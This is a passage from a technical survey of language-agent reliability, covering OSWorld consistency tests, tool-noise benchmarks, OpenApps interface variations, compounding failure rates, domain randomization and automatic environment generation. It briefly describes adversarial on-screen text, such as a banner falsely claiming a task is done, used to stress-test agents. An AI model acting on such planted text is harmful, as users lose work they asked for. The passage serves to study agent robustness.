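| GPT-5 | 57.6 / 45.4 | 68.1 / 57.6 | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.0 / 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 77.4 / 70.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 / 35.7 | 55.5 / 38.2 | 62.3 / 49.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |

For GPT-5, one attempt with clear instructions worked better than several attempts with the original ones. For Claude the two were about equal, and for Kimi the extra attempts helped more. Adding explanations raised average success by 4 to 10 points over retrying alone, so part of the unreliability came from missing information.

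These gains are probably larger than clearer requests would bring in ordinary use. If an instruction says to save a document but the checking script accepts only one file format, the clarified instruction names that format, which fixes a flaw in the test as well as an ambiguity in the request. A real customer has no checking script to consult and may not notice that the agent has failed. Still, the experiment shows that some of the inconsistency on OSWorld occurs because agents choose among reasonable readings of an instruction and the script accepts only some of them.

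### Tool errors and misleading outputs

Tool errors are common even in public benchmarks. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, replayed agents on nine public agent benchmarks with realistic tools and logged everything the tools returned. Of 177,700 returns, 24,510 (about 14 percent) were errors. They sorted the errors by surface form into eight families, which they later used to create faults for training.

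The survey is a limited guide to real deployments. Its error returns came from replayed benchmarks, where the mix of tools and tasks may differ from that of a company's own systems. It also covers only error returns, so it doesn't estimate how often outputs look normal but contain a wrong value.

Wang and colleagues cover both kinds. In their example, the correct output of a reservation lookup lists an economy ticket with one bag. They alter it in five ways:

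- an execution failure, where the lookup returns only a "service unavailable" error;
- an incomplete response, which lacks the cabin class and the number of paid bags;
- an erroneous output, which gives a first-class ticket with three bags;
- a misleading signal, a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free of charge;
- redundant information, such as timestamps and log numbers around the correct answer.

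They tested 24 models on samples from τ²-Bench, VitaBench and two sets of search questions, with four runs per task. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the stronger models, all with extended reasoning. The search questions involve no user, so they have only tool noise.

| Model | τ²-Bench: clean / tool noise / user noise | VitaBench: clean / tool noise / user noise | Search: clean / tool noise |
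|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 / 61 / 72 | 53 / 45 / 45 | 49 / 37 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87 / 56 / 78 | 47 / 34 / 40 | 49 / 33 |
| GLM-4.6 | 75 / 56 / 68 | 49 / 40 / 40 | 47 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 / 57 / 65 | 51 / 41 / 41 | 35 / 29 |
| o3 | 70 / 57 / 68 | 50 / 46 / 44 | 46 / 35 |

Qwen3-Max has the highest score on τ²-Bench when the tools are clean, but it falls behind GPT-5.2 and o3 when they become noisy. A buyer who looked only at the clean scores would choose the wrong agent for an unreliable system. Of the five models, o3 loses the least. If o3 was the reference agent, the noise was tuned to lower its score but lowered the other models' scores more.

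The paper's headline figure is an average drop in accuracy of 20.8 percent. The drop appears to be relative to the original score, because the paper reports a 24.1 percent drop for VitaBench, where scores fall by about 9 points on average.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They argue that a model can often use its knowledge of language to repair a garbled request, but has no other source for the facts that a tool should supply. Most of the difference comes from τ²-Bench, where tool noise lowers scores by 22 points on average and user noise lowers them by 7. On VitaBench, tool noise lowers scores by 10 points and user noise by 8.

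Noise in the middle of a task usually did more damage than noise near the beginning or end. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that an agent explores cautiously at first and has few choices left at the end, but in the middle it acts on what it has gathered and treats a false reading as reliable. In a sample of runs, the model's uncertainty about its next words stayed high from the middle onward under tool noise, but was highest at the first step under user noise. The researchers treat these patterns as correlations that provide little evidence about causes.

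The researchers also claim that reasoning models are generally less robust than others because they build elaborate arguments around the noise, but the main results are more mixed. The researchers tested eight models both with and without extended reasoning, and six of them lost a smaller share of their τ²-Bench score to tool noise when reasoning was on. Reasoning may still produce the false arguments they describe, but it did not usually make agents more fragile on that benchmark.

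The samples are small, with about 12 airline and 28 retail tasks, a quarter of those in each τ²-Bench scenario. The breakdown by type of noise needs more caution than the overall results, because one table gives DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-3.5-turbo identical scores in every column.

### Why two studies of tool faults disagree

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed at random, which seems to contradict the large drops above. A natural explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of fault. Rabanser and colleagues mostly used explicit errors such as timeouts, while AgentNoiseBench adds wrong facts and misleading notes. An agent can detect a timeout and retry the call, but a believable wrong number gives it no reason to retry.

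The results by type do not fit this explanation. In AgentNoiseBench, explicit execution failures did the most damage, lowering the average score to 0.31. On retail tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 73.2 percent to 34.8 percent with execution failures, 49.9 percent with wrong facts and 54.5 percent with misleading notes.

An agent may detect a fault without being able to recover from it. An explicit error is easy to detect, but the agent recovers only if another call succeeds or another tool has the same information. Explicit errors can therefore be almost harmless when they are brief and very harmful when they persist. A wrong value is hard to detect, but it causes failure only when the task depends on that value. For example, a false flight number doesn't matter when a customer is asking about bags.

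How often errors reach the agent also matters. If the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues followed their published pseudocode, only about 2 percent of calls returned an error to the agent. Their faults also occurred at random, so many would have affected calls that mattered little. Wang and colleagues instead altered what they call key interaction interfaces and tuned the noise to lower a strong agent's success.

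The choice of tasks explains some of the remaining disagreement between the two studies. Rabanser and colleagues used airline tasks from τ-bench, and the airline tasks in AgentNoiseBench were also fairly resistant to execution failures. GPT-5.2 kept 84 percent of its clean score on them, compared with 48 percent on retail tasks. It lost 38 percent of its accuracy on the GAIA questions under random faults, more than the 25 percent it lost on τ²-Bench with tuned noise. The two studies therefore conflict less for this model than their summaries suggest, although its reasoning settings may have differed between them.

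For now, differences in how often errors reached the agent, and in whether it could get past them, seem to explain the results better than whether the faults were explicit or plausible. To measure how much each factor contributes, an experiment could give the same agents explicit errors and wrong values on the same calls, with and without a working retry.

### Changed formats and tool names

Renamed fields and altered date formats did little harm in tests by Rabanser and colleagues, but these changes may be an easy case, because a language model can readily match "flightNumber" to "flight_number". Real updates can also merge two tools into one, or switch a price from dollars to cents without renaming the field. The switch to cents is more like a wrong value than a new format, because the output looks normal and the agent misreads it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes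 cover only some of the shifts agents face in practice.

### Changed page appearance and content

Agents that work through a screen have to find buttons and fields by looking at them. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built *OpenApps*, a set of six simple apps that includes a calendar, a messenger and a map. Researchers can change the apps' appearance and content through a settings file. The team tested seven agents in more than 10,000 runs on 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. A run succeeded only if the app's final state matched the target exactly.

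They applied eight variations to all the apps, one at a time. Changes to appearance included a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read font. Changes to content included long descriptions, misleading descriptions and a German translation. One variation added adversarial text, such as a banner claiming that the task was already complete, which is closer to an attack than to natural variation.

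Kimi-VL, a small open model, averaged 63 percent success in its best version of the apps and 4 percent in its worst. Its success fell most with the German translation and the adversarial text, so natural variation may not account for the full range. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation of success was more than twice as large across versions as within a single version.

Larger models' success rates also varied widely on single tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 sent a message successfully in 75 percent of runs in one version and 20 percent in another, and GPT-4o ranged from 42 percent to zero. Some of this spread is chance, because the best and worst of eight results will differ even if the versions are equally hard. If every version had a true success rate of 50 percent and was run a dozen times, the best and worst results would typically be about 40 points apart. Kimi-VL's range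 is harder to attribute to chance because its success rates are averaged over many tasks.

No variation harmed every agent. Some models succeeded more often with the German version, and others less often. A dark theme hurt UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, but the other agents did not show the same pattern. UI-TARS usually did better at higher screen resolutions, but a high resolution made it much worse in the dark theme. A developer who tuned the resolution on the default theme could therefore choose a setting that works badly for users of the dark theme.

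*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) credits OpenApps with varying appearance and content independently, but notes that its apps lack the depth of real products and that its template-generated tasks were not separately validated. Most of the agents are from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current models.

In a more recent comparison on real desktop software, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the OSWorld environment that did not affect how anything worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's fell from 45.4 to 41.6 percent, which was not significant, and Kimi 2.5's barely moved from about 36 percent. The researchers point out that Kimi was already inconsistent in the unchanged environment, so the changes had less consistency to disrupt.

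These results understate the effect of the changes, because each set of three runs included one in the original environment. Claude's average success fell from 70.2 to 67.5 percent across the three runs. If its unaltered run was typical, the two altered runs averaged about 66 percent, a drop of about 4 percentage points instead of 2.7. That is still far smaller than the largest ranges in OpenApps.

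### The agent's own choice of plan

On OSWorld, Agent S3 solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10), but about 36 percent in all ten (pass^10). One possible reason is that it chose a different approach on each run. An agent asked to reformat a spreadsheet column might use the menus, a keyboard shortcut or a short program, and some of these go wrong more easily than others.

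Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first tested whether keeping one plan across runs would help three open models that already used deterministic decoding. Each model wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, then reused it on every run. The results were mixed. With the fixed plan, Qwen's pass^3 rose from 16.6 to 21.9 percent, but it had been 22.2 percent with ordinary sampling and no fixed plan. OpenCUA's pass^3 rose by less than a point to 18.8 percent, compared with 12.5 percent with ordinary sampling. UI-TARS fell from 20.5 to 16.9 percent.

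The paper reports that UI-TARS still had a significant net gain of 14 consistently solved tasks over ordinary sampling. This doesn't match its pass^3, which rose by only 1.7 points, or about six of the 369 tasks. On either figure, a fixed plan did not dependably improve results. The agent commits to a plan before knowing whether the plan works, so a bad one now fails on every run.

The researchers then ran each task several times with the clarified instructions, compared the successful and failed attempts, and gave the agent a plan based on both. They refined the plan after another set of runs. The table shows pass^3 in percent.

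| Model | No plan from past runs | First plan | Refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 |

With the refined plans, pass^3 rose more than average success for GPT-5 (7.5 points versus 4.4) and Kimi (4.2 points versus 0.8). This is consistent with the plans making the agents' choices more stable, but the plans also contained advice about past mistakes, so stability may not be the only cause.

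Claude became significantly less reliable with the first plan and roughly recovered with the second. The researchers suspect the program that compared the attempts caused the drop. Claude often works by writing code, which can change files without a visible effect on screen, and the program may have missed those changes and given incomplete advice.

The procedure also had advantages that a deployed agent would often lack. The researchers used the true result of every earlier run to identify the successful attempts, and the agent then repeated exactly the same task. An airline agent handling a new request has no record of successful attempts at that request.

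### How small failure rates add up

Even rare faults can make a long task unreliable. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step fails with probability $q$, the steps are independent, and any failed step ruins the task. The probability of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-q)^n$$

For a task of 50 steps, this gives:

| Failure rate per step | Success on one run | Success on four runs in a row |
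|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 2% |

To finish 90 percent of such tasks, an agent would need a failure rate of about 0.2 percent per step. Recovering from mistakes has the same effect as lowering the failure rate. If the agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but notices and fixes four out of five of them, only 0.2 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate rises from 61 to 90 percent.

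Independence is a bad assumption when failures share a cause. Suppose the reservation system is overloaded in one run in ten, each step in those runs fails with probability 10 percent, and nothing fails in the other runs. The average failure rate is still 1 percent per step, but the agent now completes about 90 percent of runs instead of 61 percent, because the failures are concentrated in the few overloaded runs, which almost always fail. In general, if the failure rate varies between runs but stays constant within each one, average success is at least as high as the formula gives for the average rate, because $(1-q)^n$ is convex in $q$.

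The assumption is also wrong when the agent fails the same step every time. If 39 percent of tasks contain one step that the agent can never complete, and it completes all the other tasks, its average success rate is again 61 percent. The average success rate and the number of steps are therefore not enough to work out how often individual steps fail.

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. Ullrich and colleagues counted an average of 1.5 action loops per failed run and 0.2 per successful one. If an agent clicks the same unresponsive button ten times, all ten failures have the same cause. Treating them as independent would exaggerate the failure rate and make longer tasks look less feasible than they are.

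Assuming independence can make a forecast of recovery too optimistic. For example, a booking agent that reads the wrong cabin class may use it to calculate the baggage fee, explain the fee to the customer and check the final booking. Each later check relies on the same wrong information, so the agent is less likely to catch the mistake than if it looked up the class again.

Rabanser and colleagues offer a limited test of the simple formula. If every tool call carried the same independent risk of failure, random faults should turn a larger share of an agent's successes into failures on harder GAIA questions, which usually need more calls. They found no systematic relationship between robustness and difficulty, but most models lost little accuracy to faults at any difficulty level, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

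The share of runs that have an error depends on whether errors are independent. Dong and colleagues' survey of tool errors found an overall error rate of about 14 percent. At that rate, 77 percent of runs with ten tool calls would have at least one error if errors were independent. If most errors came from a few broken tools, many more runs would have none, while the runs that needed those tools would have the same error repeatedly.

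## Training under randomly varied conditions

The changes that make agents fail in tests can also be used in training. Domain randomization means training under conditions drawn at random from a chosen range, so that the agent cannot rely on one version of its environment. Robotics researchers developed the method to move neural networks from simulators to real machines. Developers of language agents now vary tools, prompts and interfaces in a similar way.

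### The procedure and its objective

1. The developer chooses which features of the environment may vary, such as the position of a button or the names of the tools.
2. For each feature, the developer sets a range of numbers or a list of options.
3. Before each rollout, the training software draws a value for every feature and sets up the environment accordingly.
4. The agent attempts the task, the verifier scores the rollout, and the algorithm updates the weights as usual.

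If $\phi$ stands for the chosen ranges and $p_\phi(c)$ for the resulting distribution over conditions, training looks for the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\phi}\big[J(\theta; c)\big]$$

where $J(\theta; c)$ is the agent's success rate under conditions $c$. The simplest choice draws each of $d$ features independently and uniformly between a lower bound $\phi_i^L$ and an upper bound $\phi_i^H$.

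In the earlier example, two booking agents each succeed 95 percent of the time on a fixed site. If the software instead puts the confirmation button in one of ten places at random, the agent that finds the button by its label still succeeds 95 percent of the time. The agent that always clicks the same spot drops to about 9.5 percent, so training now rewards reading the label.

### Origins in robotics

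Simulated practice is cheap and safe, but a simulator never matches a real robot exactly. Before 2017, several groups had trained controllers on varied simulated physics, and one had flown a real drone with a policy trained in varied simulated scenes. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested whether training on varied simulations could work for tasks that need precision. They trained a network on only simulated images to locate an object on a table from a single camera image.

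For each image, they varied the lights, the camera's position and angle, the textures of every surface, and the number and shape of other objects on the table. The textures were random colours, gradients and checker patterns, and were not meant to look realistic. Their idea was that, with enough variety in training, the network would treat the real world as one more variation.

On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. The variety of textures mattered more than the number of images. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures, but with 1,000 textures, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000.

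OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) includes a cleaner comparison of two vision models, one trained with randomized images and one without. The model trained without randomization had an error in judging the cube's orientation of 4.0 degrees in simulation and 128.8 degrees on real images, about the same as random guessing. The model trained with randomization had errors of 6.5 and 7.8 degrees, so it was less accurate in simulation but kept nearly all of its accuracy on real images.

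Both experiments concern perception. The networks had to recognize a scene, and no action of theirs could change what they saw next.

### Automatic domain randomization

Setting ranges manually becomes difficult as the number of features grows. For the policy that moved the hand, Akkaya and colleagues used an algorithm they call automatic domain randomization (ADR), which sets the ranges during training.

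1. Every range starts as a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The algorithm picks one feature and one of its two bounds at random. It sets the feature to that bound and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. It runs the policy in this environment and adds the result to a list for that bound.
4. Once the list has $m$ results, the algorithm averages them and clears the list. If the average is at or above a high threshold $t_H$, it moves the bound outward by a step $\Delta$. If the average is at or below a low threshold $t_L$, it moves the bound inward. Otherwise the bound stays where it is.
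5. Between these tests, the policy trains on rollouts with every feature drawn from its current range.

A range therefore widens only while the policy copes at its edge. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real value is about 9.8). The researchers measured overall breadth as the average logarithm of the ranges' widths:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

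Each policy was tested in ten trials on the real robot, using the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| Policy | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early snapshot | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
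| ADR, middle snapshot | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, late snapshot | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest run at larger scale | Not given | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The hand-set policy and the late ADR snapshot were trained for the same time and with the same settings, except for the distribution of conditions. They scored about the same in simulation, but the ADR snapshot did far better on the robot. The difference in $\mathcal{H}$ implies that the ADR ranges were, on average, at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones.

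The comparison is somewhat unfair to hand-set ranges, because the team had tuned them for an earlier version of the robot and simulator. A policy from that earlier project averaged 18.8 successes on the old set-up but only 4.0 on the new one. Ranges tuned for the new set-up might have closed part of the gap, but tuning them would have required the manual work that ADR avoids.

Fully solving the Rubik's cube took 43 successful moves. With the same amount of training, the policy trained with hand-set randomization averaged 1.8 moves and the one trained with ADR averaged 3.8. The best policy, which trained with ADR for months at a larger scale, averaged 26.8 moves and completed the full sequence in two of ten trials. It relied on a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 moves and never finished. The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together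 and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained under any of these conditions but still made some moves in each, though the researchers did not measure how often.

ADR cannot be applied directly to all of a language agent's training conditions. It widens numerical ranges, such as the range of gravity values in a simulator, and a list of possible tool names has no such range. A developer could order some features by hand, for example by the number of fields renamed or the share of a prompt removed.

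### How many variations prevent memorization

An agent trained on a small set of conditions can memorize each one. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how large the set has to be to prevent this. They built Procgen, 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level's layout, artwork and object placement. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on levels they had not seen.

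Agents strongly overfitted to small sets of training levels in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding more levels also raised training scores. The researchers suggest that the easier levels in a large set prepare the agent for the harder ones.

In another experiment, the agent played the levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one to reach the next. Its training score rose steadily, and it became competent at the first several levels in most games. But when the researchers shuffled the order, its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

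*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while Procgen's more varied games needed over 10,000. Agents trained on more levels usually needed more interaction to learn. The network's size and design and the choice of levels also affect generalization. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalized better. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) reduced the average shortfall against a target score from 0.58 to 0.36, with changes that included showing the network several frames at once and widening its layers. *DRED* (2024) reports a smaller generalization gap when training favours levels where the agent's predictions of its own return are most wrong.

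A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels can be misleading, because an agent that plays badly everywhere also has a small gap, as Cobbe and colleagues noticed in some games. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure* (Keshari, 2026) therefore compares agents with a player that presses buttons at random. In the game Heist, agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on those levels, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels, the agents were indistinguishable from random play at 8 million steps, and training them to 25 million did not improve their scores.

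Keshari also found that the way an agent picks its actions can reverse the result. In the game Miner, agents that sampled from their action probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, compared with 1.17 for random play. The same agents scored only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. These training runs were much shorter than the original ones, so many of the policies still gave similar probabilities to several actions. Even so, researchers comparing training methods should report which rule they used, just as they should report the temperature for a language model.

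The figure of 10,000 levels can't be used to estimate how much variation language agents need. Procgen's networks started from random weights and had to learn to interpret pixels, whereas a language model has already learned that "booking" and "reservation" mean much the same. Counting combinations can also exaggerate variety. Ten tools with five possible names each give almost ten million combinations, but a model can handle them all by memorizing fifty names.

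### Varying tools, prompts and interfaces

Many features of a language agent's environment are text, so the training software can rewrite them easily. Keeping the rest of the environment consistent with the change is difficult. In the booking example, the software might vary the following features.

| Feature | Example of a change | What else has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | "get_reservation" becomes "fetch_booking" | Every mention of the tool in the prompt, and a layer that translates the agent's calls |
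| Parameter formats | Dates as 2026-10-07 or 7 Oct 2026 | The tool's description, which has to state the format |
| Output layout | A table replaces nested fields | Nothing, if every value keeps its label and unit |
| System prompt | A shorter policy document | The verifier, if a rule has changed |
| Starting state | Other customers and flights | The correct final database |
| Page appearance | The confirm button moves | The verifier, if it relies on screen positions |
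| Harness | The software summarizes old messages | The code that reads the agent's actions |

MiniMax's *Aligning to What* (2025), a post about the Chinese company's M2 model, describes how the company came to train this way. The team first assumed that training an agent with more, and more varied, tools would teach it to handle unfamiliar ones. Benchmark scores rose, but performance collapsed after small changes, such as moving the model to another harness. The team concluded that five things can change within a task: the set of tools, the system prompt, the user's request, the environment and the tools' responses. Adding tools had addressed only the first, so the team built a data pipeline that varies all five.

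*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report, describes how the company varied training conditions for different kinds of tasks. For web research, MiniMax collected rollouts from several strong models and changed the harness between runs. It sampled each finance and spreadsheet task under several harnesses. For office work, it wrote requests at different levels of detail, and for slide-making, it mixed in rollouts that used other software libraries. For building applications, it gave full expert instructions to the models that produced the examples, then removed parts of those instructions before training M2 on the examples. M2 therefore had to learn the recommended practices without always seeing them in its prompt.

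Much of this is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded actions, and it does not maximize the objective above directly. MiniMax keeps only rollouts that pass its checks, which can shift the mix of conditions. If $s(c)$ is the recording model's success rate under conditions $c$, the accepted rollouts follow

$$q(c) \propto p_\phi(c)\, s(c)$$

Suppose the teacher model succeeds 80 percent of the time in one harness and 20 percent in another. If it makes the same number of attempts in each and only the successes are kept, the easier harness produces four times as many training examples. Unless the developer corrects for this, the student gets the least practice in the conditions where the teacher fails most often.

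MiniMax also varies the harness during reinforcement learning. *Forge* (2026) describes its training system, which accepts any harness. The harness sends its requests for text to a central gateway, which records them for training, so the system needs no information about how the harness manages memory or divides the work. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the design has worked with hundreds of harnesses and thousands of tool-call formats.

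The evidence that the varied conditions caused the improvement is weak. MiniMax's post says that M2 exceeded expectations in unfamiliar harnesses in internal tests, but it gives no scores and no comparison with a model trained without the variations. The model card for the later M2.1 claims strong results across several coding harnesses. M2.1 also scored higher than M2 on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified (74.0 versus 69.4 percent), but a new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways. A more informative experiment would train the same starting model twice with equal numbers of rollouts, once in a single harness and once in many, and test both resulting models in harnesses that neither had used.

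Some harness changes still hurt M2. The model reasons between its actions and relies on having its earlier reasoning in the conversation. According to MiniMax, many of the performance problems users reported came from software that deletes this reasoning. Training in varied harnesses may not help when a harness removes information that the task requires.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models as agents on three simple games and a simulated shopping site. They found that training benefits from diverse starting states with several rollouts from each. Their standard batch had 8 starting prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt.

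When the number of rollouts is fixed at 128, using more starting states leaves fewer attempts at each one. Under GRPO, this choice affects how accurately the algorithm can evaluate a rollout. If every rollout in a group had a different starting state, one could get a positive advantage just because its start was easy. This effect averages out over many groups, but it makes each update noisier. Using the same starting state for the whole group removes this source of noise, and the same reasoning applies to tool names or page layouts. The models had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the best balance between starting states and attempts per state may be different for larger models.

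Software such as OpenApps already lets researchers vary a page's appearance by changing themes, fonts and content in a settings file. OpenApps checks the app's final state to decide whether a task is complete, so moving a button would not affect the reward. Ullrich and colleagues used these variations to test agents, but a developer could train on some and keep the rest for testing.

### Ranges that miss the real variation

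Randomization helps little with a feature that the developer never thought to vary. When Tobin and colleagues trained a network on images of the target object alone, its average error rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm on photographs that included other objects, but only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm on photographs without them. Varying the lights, textures and camera angles did not teach the network to ignore an unfamiliar object. MiniMax's first attempt failed similarly, because training with a larger set of tools did not prepare the model for another harness.

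The ranges can also cover each feature separately but miss how the features occur together. Suppose an overloaded reservation system makes responses slow and calls fail in the same 10 percent of runs. If the training software gives each problem an independent 10 percent chance, the two coincide in only 1 percent of rollouts, so the agent gets a tenth of the practice it needs with an overload. The software could fix this by drawing an "overload" setting first and then choosing the delay and failure rate together.

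### Ranges that are too wide

Learning slows down when the conditions are too varied from the start. Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on the block task with four fixed levels of randomization and compared them with a run that widened its ranges gradually. The wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took, and the gradual run reached high performance much sooner than any of the fixed ones. They tested all the policies in simulation, on a distribution of conditions they had set by hand. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a policy starting from scratch would never learn, because it would succeed too rarely to get a useful signal.

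In GRPO, a group of eight rollouts provides no learning signal if all of them fail. This happens in about 6 percent of groups when the success rate is 30 percent, but in 92 percent when it is 1 percent, so most of the computation is wasted. Pretrained language models often begin with some ability to do the task, so their training is less likely to stall completely than that of a robot policy that starts from random weights.

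Wide ranges can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose a booking agent can act directly, which succeeds 99 percent of the time with reliable tools and 50 percent with unreliable ones. Or it can check everything repeatedly, which succeeds 90 percent of the time with either because the extra steps sometimes exhaust the customer's patience. If the agent cannot tell which tools it has, and a share $u$ of training rollouts have unreliable ones, checking gives the higher average when

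$$0.90 > 0.99 - 0.49u$$

or when $u$ is above about 18 percent. A developer who makes the tools unreliable in 30 percent of rollouts therefore gets the cautious agent. If only 2 percent of real systems are unreliable, that agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, while the direct one would have managed 98 percent. The example is hypothetical, but the trade-off follows from maximizing an average over conditions that the agent cannot distinguish. An agent that can work out its conditions from early tool responses can avoid much of the cost.

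### Variations that change the correct answer

Randomization assumes that the varied features have no bearing on the right answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) makes the condition explicit for images. If $x$ is the relevant part of a scene, such as an object's position, and $e$ is the irrelevant part, such as its texture, then the correct label $y$ has to satisfy

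$$p(y \mid x, e) = p(y \mid x)$$

In robot vision, it is usually easy to vary the conditions without changing the correct action, since repainting a block does not move it. Rewording an instruction, however, can change its meaning. If a program rewrites "the cheapest flight that arrives before noon" as "a cheap morning flight", several bookings become reasonable, but the verifier still accepts only one. If it changes "7 October" to "7/10", an American reader may take the date to be 10 July.

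Such errors do more damage in training than in testing, because the algorithm reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose seven of eight rollouts follow the altered request sensibly and score 0, while one misreads it and scores 1 because its result matches the old answer. Under GRPO, the misreading gets an advantage of 2.65 and each sensible rollout gets −0.38. If the same kind of error occurs in many tasks, the agent learns to disregard what users ask for.

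MiniMax creates several versions of a command-line task by removing hints and file paths from the instructions, then grades every version with the same tests. This discourages tests that depend on a specific wording. It does not ensure that every version is still solvable, since a test may look for a file in a location that the shortened instructions no longer mention.

A developer can catch broken environments by running a known correct solution under each randomly drawn set of conditions and discarding the sets where it fails. For example, if the software has renamed a tool in the prompt but not in the translation layer, the solution will fail immediately. This check would miss a flight request whose meaning changed when it was reworded, because the stored solution would still book the flight that the verifier checks for. To find that kind of error, a person or another model has to read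 the new request without seeing the old answer and decide which flight to book.

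## Generating many training environments automatically

Varying names, layouts and prompts changes how an environment looks, but the agent still practises on the same underlying system. An agent that has trained on a hundred versions of one booking system has never had to figure out how a hospital's or a warehouse's system works. To give it that practice, developers need many environments with different tools, data and rules.

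There are too few hand-built environments to train agents for varied conditions. τ²-Bench covers three domains, and the AppWorld test suite simulates nine phone apps. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvScaler* that researchers built such environments for testing, and that access to real systems is often restricted. Chen and colleagues describe manual construction as costly and hard to scale. Several groups have therefore used language models to write the environments.

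### What a pipeline has to produce

An automatic pipeline has to produce four things that agree with one another:

- tools that the agent can call;
- a database that the tools read and change;
- a task that the agent can complete with those tools and that data;
- a verifier that recognizes when the task is complete.

A task to cancel order 512, for example, needs an order 512 in the database, a tool that can cancel it, and a verifier that checks whether it was cancelled.

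A team at Apple, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, use a language model to write a solution program $\pi^*$ for each task. If $v$ is the verifier and $\text{Db}^0$ the starting database, they keep the task only when

$$v(\text{Db}^0) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v(\text{Exec}(\pi^*, \text{Db}^0)) = 1$$

The first condition removes tasks that count as complete before the agent does anything, and the second removes tasks that the solution program cannot complete.

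Some faulty tasks can still pass. The model that writes the solution sees the whole database, so its program may use a reservation number that the agent can't find through the tools. The verifier may also accept this solution but reject other correct ones.

### The LongCat pipeline

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in more than 10,000 environments across more than 20 domains. The pipeline for its tool-use environments has seven steps.

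1. **Domain description.** From a short description of a domain, the pipeline generates a set of tools, a format for the database they share, and a list of which tools use which parts of it.
2. **Code and tests.** It writes the code for the database and the tools. Unit tests, which check one function at a time, and a debugging agent then look for errors. More than 95 percent of the designs become working tools.
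3. **Dependency graph.** It links the tools in a graph, where an arrow from one tool to another means that the second needs something the first provides. Each domain's graph has more than 60 tools.
4. **Tool chain.** It samples a chain of tools from the graph, with a lower chance of picking tools it has already used. For each tool in the chain, it adds the records that the tool needs to the database.
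5. **Task.** It generates a task that the chain can solve, along with a profile for the simulated user and a grading rubric. Several rounds of checks are meant to ensure that the rubric accepts any working chain and rejects incomplete attempts.
6. **Expansion.** It adds more tools around the chain, working outward through the graph. A tool can join only if every tool it depends on is already present and has complete records.
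7. **Further chains.** It decides whether to start another chain from the unused tools. The decision depends on how complex the environment already is, how many tools remain, and how many attempts a strong solver needs to find another valid chain among them. Every finished environment has at least 20 tools.

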